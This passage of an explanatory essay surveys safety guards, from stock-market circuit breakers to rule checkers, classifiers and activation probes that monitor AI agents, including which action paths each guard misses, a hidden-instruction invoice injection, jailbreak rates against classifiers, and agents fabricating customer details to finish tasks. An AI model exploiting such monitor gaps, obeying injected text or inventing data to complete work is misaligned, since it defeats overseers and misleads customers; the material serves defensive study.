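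The SEC had already adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 to prevent this kind of failure. It requires brokers with direct access to a market to check orders before they go out. Their controls must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and reject orders that have unreasonable prices or sizes or appear to be duplicates. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer can't loosen them. The rule was in force when Knight's system failed, and Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under it, which charged that the firm lacked adequate controls.

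Since 2013, American exchanges have also applied price bands to individual shares. For most large companies, the band extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If quotes remain stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Separate rules halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%, while a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. (The two shorter halts don't apply near the close.)

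An EU regulation on algorithmic trading that took effect in January 2018 requires investment firms to have a kill function, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders on every trading venue to which they are connected. Firms must also automatically limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. Their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.

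A kill function stops further damage but cannot reverse completed trades. By the time Knight's system stopped, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion more of some stocks than it had sold, and sold about $3.15 billion more of others than it had bought. Cancelling its remaining orders would still have left it with these positions. The pre-trade checks are therefore the more valuable protection, because they act before a trade takes place.

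### Do trading halts calm markets?

A halt gives people time to check whether a price makes sense, but traders who expect one may sell while they still can, which pushes prices towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, shows how it arises in a mathematical model of a market. In the model, volatility increases as the price nears the threshold, and a halt becomes more likely.

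In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main share index moved 5% and closed the market for the day when it moved 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index hit the first limit and took about seven minutes to reach the second after trading resumed. On 7 January it took about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to expect the second. But prices were also falling for other reasons, so the episode doesn't prove that the halts caused the rush to sell.

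The American thresholds are further apart and have worked better. They halted the market on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the S&P 500 fell less than 13% on each of those days. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But members of the group ran the system they were assessing, and four halts in one crisis are a small sample.

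Evidence from individual shares is less encouraging. In *How effective are trading pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath studied the pauses that American exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash. The pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped traders find a more accurate price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose afterwards.

Trading pauses that are sensible for one share can also cause trouble when many happen at once. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its contents by buying one and selling the other, which is difficult when trading in either keeps stopping.

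On this evidence, a halt is a good way to prevent trades at absurd prices and an unreliable way to calm people down.

### Why some guards stay on

The guards with the best records enforce narrow rules. Auto GCAS checks whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, not whether the pilot is flying well. Emergency brakes work best at a similarly narrow task, avoiding the vehicle ahead. Knight needed only to compare the number of shares it was trading with the number its customers had ordered.

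Even a narrow rule needs good information. Preventing a stall is about as clear an aim as a guard can have, but flight 72's protections acted on a false angle-of-attack reading. Lowering the nose is right in a stall but dangerous in level flight, so the false alarm did real damage. The best responses do little harm even when the guard is wrong. A five-second pause in trading comes close to this, as does rejecting an order that is a thousand times too large.

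Finally, people have to be willing to leave the guard on. For *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?* (2018), Ian Reagan, Jessica Cicchino and colleagues inspected cars that owners had brought to dealers for servicing. Systems that warn of a collision ahead or brake to prevent it were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but systems that warn drivers about drifting out of their lane, or steer them back, were on in only 51%. Lane systems also enforce a narrow rule with a fairly harmless response, but they can activate many times on an ordinary drive, which is apparently why about half of the owners had turned them off.

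## How are the actions of AI agents checked against written rules?

A language model only produces text. To turn that text into actions, developers connect the model to a program called a harness, which reads the model's requests, runs the tools and returns the results. Many guards on AI agents compare each request with written rules before the harness carries it out. Like the guards that Schneider and Ray studied, these guards work best with rules about what must never happen, but they can check only the actions that reach them.

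### Where should the guard sit?

Anderson required a guard to check every relevant action. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, examined how close guards for AI agents come to this. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. For example, an agent may call a tool on another computer or on its own, start a second program, open a network connection directly, pass work to another agent or schedule a job for later. They then identified eight arrangements, one of them with no guard, and worked out which paths each one checks. Their results give these totals:

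| Where the guard sits | Paths checked, of 15 | Paths that depend on the set-up | What the guard can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 | 3 | Full content of those tool calls |
| The same, with direct network connections blocked | 1, and 1 closed | 4 | The same |
| The same, with local tools also behind the gateway | 3, and 1 closed | 4 | Full content of all these tool calls |
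| The harness's own permission settings | 5 | 1 | Tool name, details and session |
| Permission settings plus a gateway | 5 | 1 | Both of the above |
| Rule-checking program inside the harness | 5 | 1 | Details of each call |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 1 | Files, network addresses and processes |

A gateway is a separate program that tool calls pass through before reaching the tool. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles every program's requests to open files, start other programs or use the network.

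The table shows a trade-off between how many actions a guard covers and how much detail it gets about each one. If the email and payments assistant sends a transfer through a gateway, the guard can read the recipient and the amount, so it can apply the daily cap. A guard in the kernel covers far more paths, but it would record only that some process had connected to the bank's address, and it also picks up activity from unrelated programs. It couldn't enforce a $500 cap, though it could enforce a cruder rule, such as keeping the assistant out of the customer records folder.

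Adding guards doesn't always add coverage. Guards outside the kernel can't check five of the 15 paths, however they are arranged, so putting a gateway in front of a harness that already checks its tool calls gives the guards more data to inspect but doesn't cover any new paths. Closing a path can be simpler than checking it. If the assistant can pay people through both a transfer tool and a web browser, removing the browser lets a guard on the transfer tool cover every payment.

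Toyoda and colleagues tested the arrangements by replaying 15 fixed actions, without a language model, and comparing each guard's records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel. The actions used four of the 15 paths. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, used the network directly or read credentials. The arrangement with permission settings and a gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, a guard in the kernel, checked seven of those eight but none of the tool calls. Together the two arrangements would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, which is a good reason to combine guards at different levels.

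ActPlane did much worse than the table suggests, because the table counts both kinds of tool call in the test as ones a guard in the kernel can check. Toyoda and colleagues explain that 13 paths is the most a guard in that position could check, and that a real product checks only the kinds of kernel event its makers have covered. The figures for the 11 untested paths come from analysis alone. "Checked" also means only that the guard had a chance to decide, and a badly written rule can still let the action through. The study still gives buyers a useful question to ask suppliers, since most of the products it classifies are in positions that cover few paths.

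### The parts of a rule

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules that a guard can apply to an agent. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is any transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The agent can therefore pay the son without asking, but it needs approval to pay a new employee also called Bob.

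The assistant's daily cap would look like this:

```
rule @daily_cap
trigger Transfer
check
    exceeds_daily_cap
enforce
    stop
end
```

`exceeds_daily_cap` is a short function that somebody has to write in an ordinary programming language. It would add the proposed amount to whatever the recipient has already received that day and return "true" if the total is above $500. AgentSpec gives the function the user's request and the history of the current run. If the assistant runs several times a day, the function would have to get payments from earlier runs from somewhere else, such as the bank's records.

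The response `stop` ends the whole run, as Schneider's guard would. Other possible responses are to ask the user, carry out a fixed action or prompt the language model to reconsider. The last is the weakest, because it relies on the same judgement that produced the transfer.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. The first writes and runs computer code, and they gave it 750 risky instructions from a benchmark called RedCode-Exec. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The researchers claim that AgentSpec prevented unsafe execution in over 90% of cases. Their counts support that figure if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault in question. They inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

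The second agent controlled a household robot. Without a guard, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in some categories, and with AgentSpec it carried out none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. One rule, which covered 96 dangerous situations, stopped the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that wasn't on a list of things that may get wet. The third agent drove a car and obeyed the traffic rules in all eight test scenarios.

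Checking a condition took less than three milliseconds on average, while the code agent took about 25 seconds to run and the robot about 10. The delay is therefore negligible unless the rule has to wait for a person or a language model. The main weakness is that the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests. This is a fair test of whether rules can stop dangers that someone has already described, but it gives little evidence about unforeseen ones.

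### Rules about the order of actions

Some actions are acceptable only after others. For example, a shop's customer-service agent should confirm who a customer is before it looks up an order. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a guard called Agent-C to enforce such rules. Their rule for order lookups requires that the agent has already made a successful search for the customer's account and that the order belongs to that account. The guard checks ownership in the shop's database. Without this check, a customer could prove their own identity and then ask about somebody else's order.

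Agent-C keeps a list of the agent's tool calls and their results. When the model begins to write another call, Agent-C adds it to the list and translates the list and the rules into logical formulas. A program called a solver then checks whether the formulas can all be true together. If they can't, the call would break a rule, and Agent-C makes the model write something else. With an openly available model, it can go back to the part of the call that caused the problem. Commercial providers don't reveal all the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to request a new call.

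The researchers used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether the agent is following a policy written in English. The table gives the results for the open model Qwen3-32B:

| Guard | Shop: obeyed the rules | Shop: obeyed and finished the task | Airline: obeyed the rules | Airline: obeyed and finished the task |
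|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% | 35% | 17% |
| DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 69% | 17% |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 79% | 39% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 36% |

The 100% scores are less impressive than they look. Agent-C releases a call only if it passes the rules, so by design it always obeys them if the software works. The scores don't prove that the formal rules captured everything the shop's policy meant. Kamath and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules, and a team with more experience of AgentSpec might have got better results with it.

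A guard can also help an agent do its job. With Agent-C, the agent properly completed about twice as many tasks as it did without a guard, probably because the guard steers the model towards an acceptable call instead of merely refusing the bad one. Stronger models gained less. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose from 77% to 80% on the shop tasks and from 42% to 44% on the airline tasks. It benefited more when the simulated customer asked for something forbidden. In 17 such shop cases, it took the harmful action 29% of the time without a guard and never with Agent-C.

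Agent-C is slower than AgentSpec. Tasks with Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 without a guard.

Agent-C can also express the rule that a confirmation must follow every payment. A customer-service conversation finishes, unlike the endless runs in the theory, and Agent-C guarantees that any run that reaches its proper end has obeyed the rules. This guarantee is useful when the confirmation is a receipt, but less so when it is meant to show that the payment was legitimate, because the payment comes first.

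### Acting before a rule is broken

A guard that checks only the next action may step in too late, after the agent has done most of a task that it can't finish within the rules. *ProbGuard* (2025), also known as Pro2Guard, describes a guard that estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule later and can step in when the risk gets too high. The guard models the agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of situations and the probabilities of moving from one to another, which it learns from data.

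Suppose, using invented figures, that after opening the customer list the assistant drafts an email to an outside address 30% of the time, and sends half of those drafts to someone who isn't on the approved list. The chance of a violation is then 15% when the assistant opens the list and 50% once it has drafted the email. A guard with a limit of 10% would step in as soon as the list was open, while one with a limit of 20% would step in only once the email was drafted.

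The lower limit gives an earlier warning, but 85% of the runs it interrupts would have been harmless. These false alarms matter less if the guard asks the user a question instead of ending the run. The estimates also depend on future runs resembling the earlier ones, as with the probabilistic shields for robots. *ProbGuard* reports that its method can improve safety in household-robot and driving tests while preserving task performance. For a rule as exact as the daily cap, prediction would be useful alongside the ordinary check but would not replace it well.

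### Permissions that follow the task and the data

The rules described so far stay the same whatever the user asks for. Progent, a guard that Toyoda and colleagues describe, aims to give an agent only the permissions it needs for its task. Its rules refer to tools and to the details of each call, and its permissions can become narrower while the agent works. If the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber's $200 invoice, the rules for that task could allow one transfer of up to $200 to the plumber and no emails. A mistake elsewhere in the task would do little damage. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published test in which attackers adapted their methods to a guard of this kind. Progent withstood the attacks, but the test used only one form of attack.

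Another system, CaMeL, controls how information moves. It works out from the user's request what the agent may do, then enforces rules about which steps the agent takes and where data may go. Suppose a plumber's invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to email the customer list to a stranger. A guard of this type can let the agent use the amount on the invoice but not follow the hidden instruction, because instructions have to come from the user.

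This approach can also partly enforce the assistant's hardest rule, the one against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. A guard can track where information comes from and treat anything derived from the customer list as personal, without judging what an email means. This makes the rule exact but stricter than the user intended, because even an email that gave only the number of customers would count as containing personal data.

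In Toyoda and colleagues' classification, AgentSpec, Progent and CaMeL all run inside the harness, where a guard checks five of the 15 paths. Even if the guard's rules are good, something else has to cover or close the other ten.

### Does blocking unsafe actions lead to safe results?

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) highlight one study in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. The reviewers attribute this to agents finding other unsafe ways to finish. If that were true of guards in general, it would be a serious problem for the approach.

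The result comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, who also used τ-bench. They tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the guarded version, the same model played three parts. It planned the next step, proposed an action and then, under separate instructions, checked the proposal against the rules. If the check failed, the model could try again up to three times. The 94% figure belongs to GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks. These are the results with no guard and with the guard that had the full rules:

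| Model and tasks | Safe completion, no guard | Safe completion, with guard | All completions, no guard | All completions, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The rate of safe completion was already between 0% and 2.6% without the guard, so the guard didn't cause the low rate. It also didn't stop the agents from finishing tasks unsafely. GPT-OSS-20B completed about a fifth of the shop tasks with or without the guard, and almost all of those completions broke a rule.

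This is hard to explain if the guard was stopping 94% of violations. Some gap is expected, because one missed violation makes a task unsafe. But even if an agent proposed five forbidden actions in one task, a guard with an independent 94% chance of stopping each would stop all five 73% of the time.

A better explanation is that the guard and the researchers checked for different things. The most common violation was using invented details. In one shop task, the customer hesitated to give any identification, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with a made-up postcode, found an account and completed the task. An audit after the runs counted any identifier that hadn't come from the shop's or airline's records as a violation, and found such identifiers in nearly 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. The guard's instructions, however, required it to approve every search for a customer's identity.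 This was sensible, since the agent can't confirm an identity without searching for one, but it meant that the guard also approved searches that used invented details.

Sah and colleagues place more emphasis on the agents' failure to recover after an objection, but their figures support this only modestly. Runs in which the guard objected and nothing else went wrong succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no objection or technical error. These small models failed at most tasks even without an objection. For GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, the guard objected on safety grounds in only three cases, and the agent succeeded in none of them.

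Kamath and colleagues got very different results on the same benchmark. Qwen3-8B, slightly smaller than either of Sah's models, obeyed the rules and finished the task in 42% of shop cases with Agent-C, up from 11% without a guard. The two studies defined violations differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the Agent-C results make it unlikely that blocking unsafe actions generally leaves an agent unable to work safely.

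The original study does provide good evidence that the guard makes agents process more text. Agents with the guard processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much, and Sah and colleagues mainly use "verifier tax" to mean this extra work. Dantas and colleagues use the term for the gap between blocked actions and safe results. They acknowledge that the finding rests on a single unreplicated study, and they give seven of their nine main claims the lowest available certainty rating.

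Sah and colleagues suggest using a short program to reject any identifier that hasn't appeared in the agent's earlier results. This rule is exact and needs no judgement about meaning, and it would have stopped the search for John Doe. The agent would still have had to persuade the customer to identify themselves, a skill that no guard can provide.

### Who writes the rules?

Wang and colleagues want organisations to be able to write their own rules, because they tolerate different risks. A hospital may require a doctor to approve every dose change an agent proposes, while a research laboratory may let the agent adjust doses by itself. An organisation need not write many rules, as Wang and colleagues needed 25 for the 750 risky coding instructions. But each rule needs someone who understands both the danger and the programming, and many organisations will be tempted to let a language model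 draft the rules.

The results of that have been mixed. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model descriptions of the agents and a few sample rules, along with example cases for the code agent and the robot. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented a violation in five of the eight driving scenarios, where the handwritten rules had prevented all eight. For the household robot, the paper reports a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%. On the usual definitions, this means that 96% of the actions the rules blocked were dangerous, but that the rules missed 29% of the dangerous ones. (Elsewhere the paper gives 96% as the share of dangerous cases that the rules stopped, which is incompatible with that recall.)

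Some of the rules the model wrote were too narrow. One protected only the system files mentioned in its examples, and another applied a bad-weather speed limit only in the fast lane. Others were too broad. When asked to prevent harm from poured liquids, the model banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. One driving rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, while the handwritten version adjusted the car's following distance.

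Kamath and colleagues had more success using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate the shop's policy into Agent-C's language. An agent using the translated rules obeyed the policy every time and completed 42% of its tasks, the same as with handwritten rules. The translated rules contained some unnecessary checks. This was one test with one policy, which was already clearly written, and that probably made the translation easier.

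Language models did much worse on a harder test. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, the models correctly translated only 25% to 34% of English descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. This isn't an error rate for guards, because describing a whole planning problem is different from writing one rule. But in both cases, a translation can be valid in the formal language and still mean the wrong thing. A guard would then enforce the wrong rule without reporting an error.

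AgentSpec has the user review and approve the rules that a model drafts. This review is hard because most of the reported mistakes were outside the readable part of the rules. A rule that stops a transfer when `exceeds_daily_cap` is true is easy to understand, but the user can't tell from the name whether the function behind it adds up the payments correctly. A user who can't read the code can still test it. For a $500 cap, for example, they could propose harmless trial payments that bring the day's total to $499, $500 and $501, and another just after midnight.

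## How reliable is a guard that is itself a learned model?

Trial payments can show whether a $500 payment cap works, but applying a rule against emailing personal data takes judgement. The sentence "She can't come in on Thursdays until the treatment ends" might reveal a colleague's illness in one email and describe a character in a novel in another.

Other rules need judgement because the harm comes from several actions together. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they publish a confidential document. A programmer could write a rule against this sequence, but not against every sequence with a similar result.

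Learned guards for such rules differ mainly in whether they examine text, the record of an agent's actions, or the guarded model's internal calculations.

### Classifiers that read text

A text classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to break a policy. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, sorted messages to and from a chatbot into categories of harmful content. Lin and colleagues class this as content moderation, which is a different job from judging an agent's actions. For example, an email can leak a customer list without containing any offensive words.

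Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers address a narrower danger, mainly that the company's model, Claude, will help people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary English about what Claude may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly restricted chemicals. Anthropic then generates artificial conversations from these rules and trains the classifiers on them.

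According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of requests designed to get past Claude's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it also raised refusals to ordinary users by 0.38%, or about 19 in 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computing.

Anthropic reports that the second version, which adds a probe, has a refusal rate of 0.05% and needs about 1% more computing. The company calls this an 87% drop in refusals, but the improvement may be smaller. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts the previous system's refusal rate at 0.073% of real traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The true false-alarm rate may also be a little under 0.05%, because that figure includes any exchanges the system was right to flag.

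### Models that read the record

A guard can also be a language model that receives a policy and a record of what the agent has done, then judges the next action. An organisation can change the policy without training a new model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works from a written policy, although the company's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* says that a classifier trained for the purpose may do better on complex risks.

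Guards of this kind can be slow and expensive. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that a monitor as capable as the guarded model could double the cost of running it. Lin and colleagues say that guards using a language model to read an agent's history often take several seconds per step and become more expensive as the history grows. Their own guard instead uses a small network that updates a fixed-size summary of the run after each action, and it averages 25 milliseconds per call.

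A large model doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports a test of how well language models identify conversations where a lot is at stake. With false alarms held to 1%, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) caught only about 55% of the high-stakes conversations.

Having the guarded model assess itself can reduce the computation a guard needs. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude then generates an assessment of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, self-assessment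 by Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

The 78% is measured only against harm that the stronger classifier found, so it isn't the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment caught. Self-assessment also isn't strictly a separate guard, and because it comes after the reply, it can alert a reviewer but can't stop that reply from reaching the user.

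### Probes that read activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight it learned in training and adds up the results. It then converts the total, z, into a probability of harm:

z = w·x + b, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

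Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant.

Probes add very little computation because the guarded model already calculates the activations. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the guarded model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads all of them needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token.

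Training a probe to check a reply as the model writes it raises two problems. One is that a single odd word could stop a harmless reply, so Cunningham and colleagues average z over 16 tokens during training. The other is that their training labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two chemistry conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph. The researchers instead give the token at position t this share of the training penalty:

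r(t) = exp(z̄(t)) / Σ exp(z̄(s)),

where z̄ is the averaged score and the sum covers all positions s in the conversation. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless barely count, so it can treat the shared paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation counts heavily.

When set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the resulting probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful replies in a collection of roughly 7,000 exchanges. It performed almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so its false alarms would disproportionately affect chemists and biologists.

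Probes have done worse in other tests. In the test of high-stakes conversations, they detected about 43% of these conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the large Llama model detected 55%. In earlier work at Anthropic, a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size. A probe's performance evidently depends heavily on the task and the training data.

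OpenAI's *Research and releases* describes similar activation classifiers, which help detect and interrupt forbidden behaviour in real time. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company designs the probes in its internal monitoring to catch as many risks as possible, even if this causes some false alarms.

### Why most alerts can be false

In the earlier example of 10,000 emails, about two-thirds of the blocked emails were false alarms. That share rises as harmful actions become rarer. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000,000 actions are harmful, and that a guard misses 10% of the harmful actions and raises false alarms on 0.5% of the rest. It catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions but also flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so about one alert in 557 is real. At five minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about 417 hours to check them all.

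More generally, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, β the miss rate and α the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

Reducing misses hardly changes the result. If the guard caught all 10 harmful actions instead of 9, one alert in 501 would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about nine in a million. Even at 0.05%, the rate Anthropic reports for its newer classifiers, a guard would raise about 500 false alerts alongside the 9 true ones.

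A second guard can check the first guard's alerts. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 8 true and 50 false alerts remain. About one in seven of these is true, and reading them all takes about five hours. But the two guards together miss about 2 of the 10 harmful actions, compared with 1 for the first guard alone.

This assumes that the guards' errors are independent. The second guard must be no more likely to flag a harmless action that the first guard flagged than any other harmless action, and no more likely to miss a harmful action that the first guard caught than any other harmful action. But an email that quotes a medical scene from a novel might mislead both guards. If the second guard kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, 1,000 would remain. Testers can avoid this assumption by measuring the second guard on alerts that the first has raised, not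 on a random sample of actions.

### Cheap checks first

Checking in stages also saves computation. The average computation per input is c₁ + e·c₂, where c₁ is the amount the first check uses, c₂ the amount the second uses, and e the share of traffic that goes on to the second. In the first two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier used about a third as much computation as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The system therefore used 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the computation needed to run the second classifier on everything. Their final system starts with a probe, which uses almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of traffic. This lowers the total from 43% to about 5.5%, an eightfold reduction that matches the one they report.

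The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because they only trigger another check, which the user doesn't notice. It has to keep misses rare because the second stage never examines what the first lets through. Out of a million exchanges, the final system's probe would send 55,000 to the second stage, which would flag about 500. The second stage combines the probe's score, weighted at 55%, with a classifier's, weighted at 45%.

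The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious failures in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
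| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cost saving is large and clear. The evidence that the final system also fails less often is weaker, because there were so few failures. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The test questions and the rewards for testers also changed over the course of testing.

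OpenAI also uses stages. Smaller classifiers select what its slower reasoning model processes, and *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes, a reviewing model and an investigating agent as successive layers of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

### How good could a judge be?

More stages and better models can't reduce errors indefinitely, because a judge is limited by the information it receives. Suppose a simple judge of outgoing emails knows only which of three groups an email belongs to. The percentages are invented:

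| What the email contains | Share of forbidden emails | Share of acceptable emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A telephone or account number | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| A name but no number | 30% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Neither | 10% | 80% | 0.1 |

The best policy is to block the group with the highest ratio first. Blocking only emails with numbers gives a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Also blocking emails with names changes these rates to 10% and 20%, and blocking everything changes them to 0% and 100%. A judge can reach the points in between by randomizing. For example, if it always blocks emails with numbers and tosses a coin for those with names, its miss rate is 25% and its false-alarm rate is 11%. Plotting the lowest false-alarm rate for each miss rate gives a trade-off curve, which statisticians call an ROC curve.

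Ray's result shows that no guard can do better than this curve with the same information. The result is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic theorem in statistics, and holds for ensembles as well as single judges. For example, if five language models voted on each email knowing only its group, and missed at most 10% of forbidden emails, they would still block at least 20% of acceptable ones.

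Real judges may be well above the curve, so combining them can still help. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier together beat either one alone. The probe uses activations computed from the same text that the classifier reads, so the combination probably used existing information better rather than adding any.

Extra information helps only if the judge is capable of using it. In another test, Ray used 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents. Each call appeared in two versions with identical wording. In one, the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from text that a tool had returned, so it had no authority. A judge that examined only the action would do no better than chance, or 50%. When judges also received the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score in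 97% of pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 56%, and one with half a billion in 50%.

### A test of 23 judges

In a larger test, Ray gave 23 models the same 132 short texts from AgentDojo, made up of 97 ordinary user requests and 35 goals that an attacker might want an agent to pursue. Ray measured each model by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858.

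Larger models weren't consistently better. Ray compared the other 22 models with Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model from Google that scored 0.813, and found none that was clearly better. But the test was too small to show that they were equally good, because a typical comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.10. The texts were also bare instructions without the context a guard would normally have, so the scores don't show how well these models would perform in use.

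AUC is a poor guide for buyers because it averages over thresholds that nobody would choose. The probes that detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations had an average AUC above 0.91. Ray recommends stating a target instead, such as missing at most 5% of violations while blocking at most 10% of acceptable actions.

### What does a calibration certificate promise?

A developer who can't eliminate misses may want a guaranteed limit on them. Statistical calibration can provide one. The developer collects known violations, has the judge score them, and sets the threshold so that few would get through. With n examples and a target miss rate of δ, the standard method accepts a threshold that misses k of them only if

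(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ δ.

The extra 1s account for the next violation, which the developer hasn't seen. With 99 examples and a target of 5%, for instance, the threshold may miss at most four.

An agent that takes many actions needs a stricter limit on the risk of each one. To keep the risk of a violation in a 10-action run below 5%, Ray divides the target by 10. Each action then has a limit of 0.5%, which requires at least 199 calibration examples. Developers who can calibrate on whole runs don't need to divide the target.

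The certificate holds however the scores are distributed. But it guarantees only an average over many possible calibration samples and many runs, so one developer's guard may do worse. It also holds only if future violations resemble the examples. Inputs crafted to mislead a guard raise its error rate, and a certificate based on ordinary violations doesn't cover them.

A certificate is empty when the only threshold that satisfies it blocks everything. This happened to all 23 of Ray's judges at a target of 5%, probably because of the sample size rather than the quality of the judges. Ray calibrated on half the texts at a time, which gives at most 18 violations. Even if a threshold misses none of them, the standard formula gives 1/19, or 5.3%, so a perfect judge would also have failed.

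At a target miss rate of 10%, the threshold for Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests. At a target of 20%, it missed about 14%, but the true rate could have been as high as 26%, so the test didn't confirm that the guard met its target. The certificate limits only the miss rate, not how much useful work the guard blocks.

### Why tests on recorded actions can mislead

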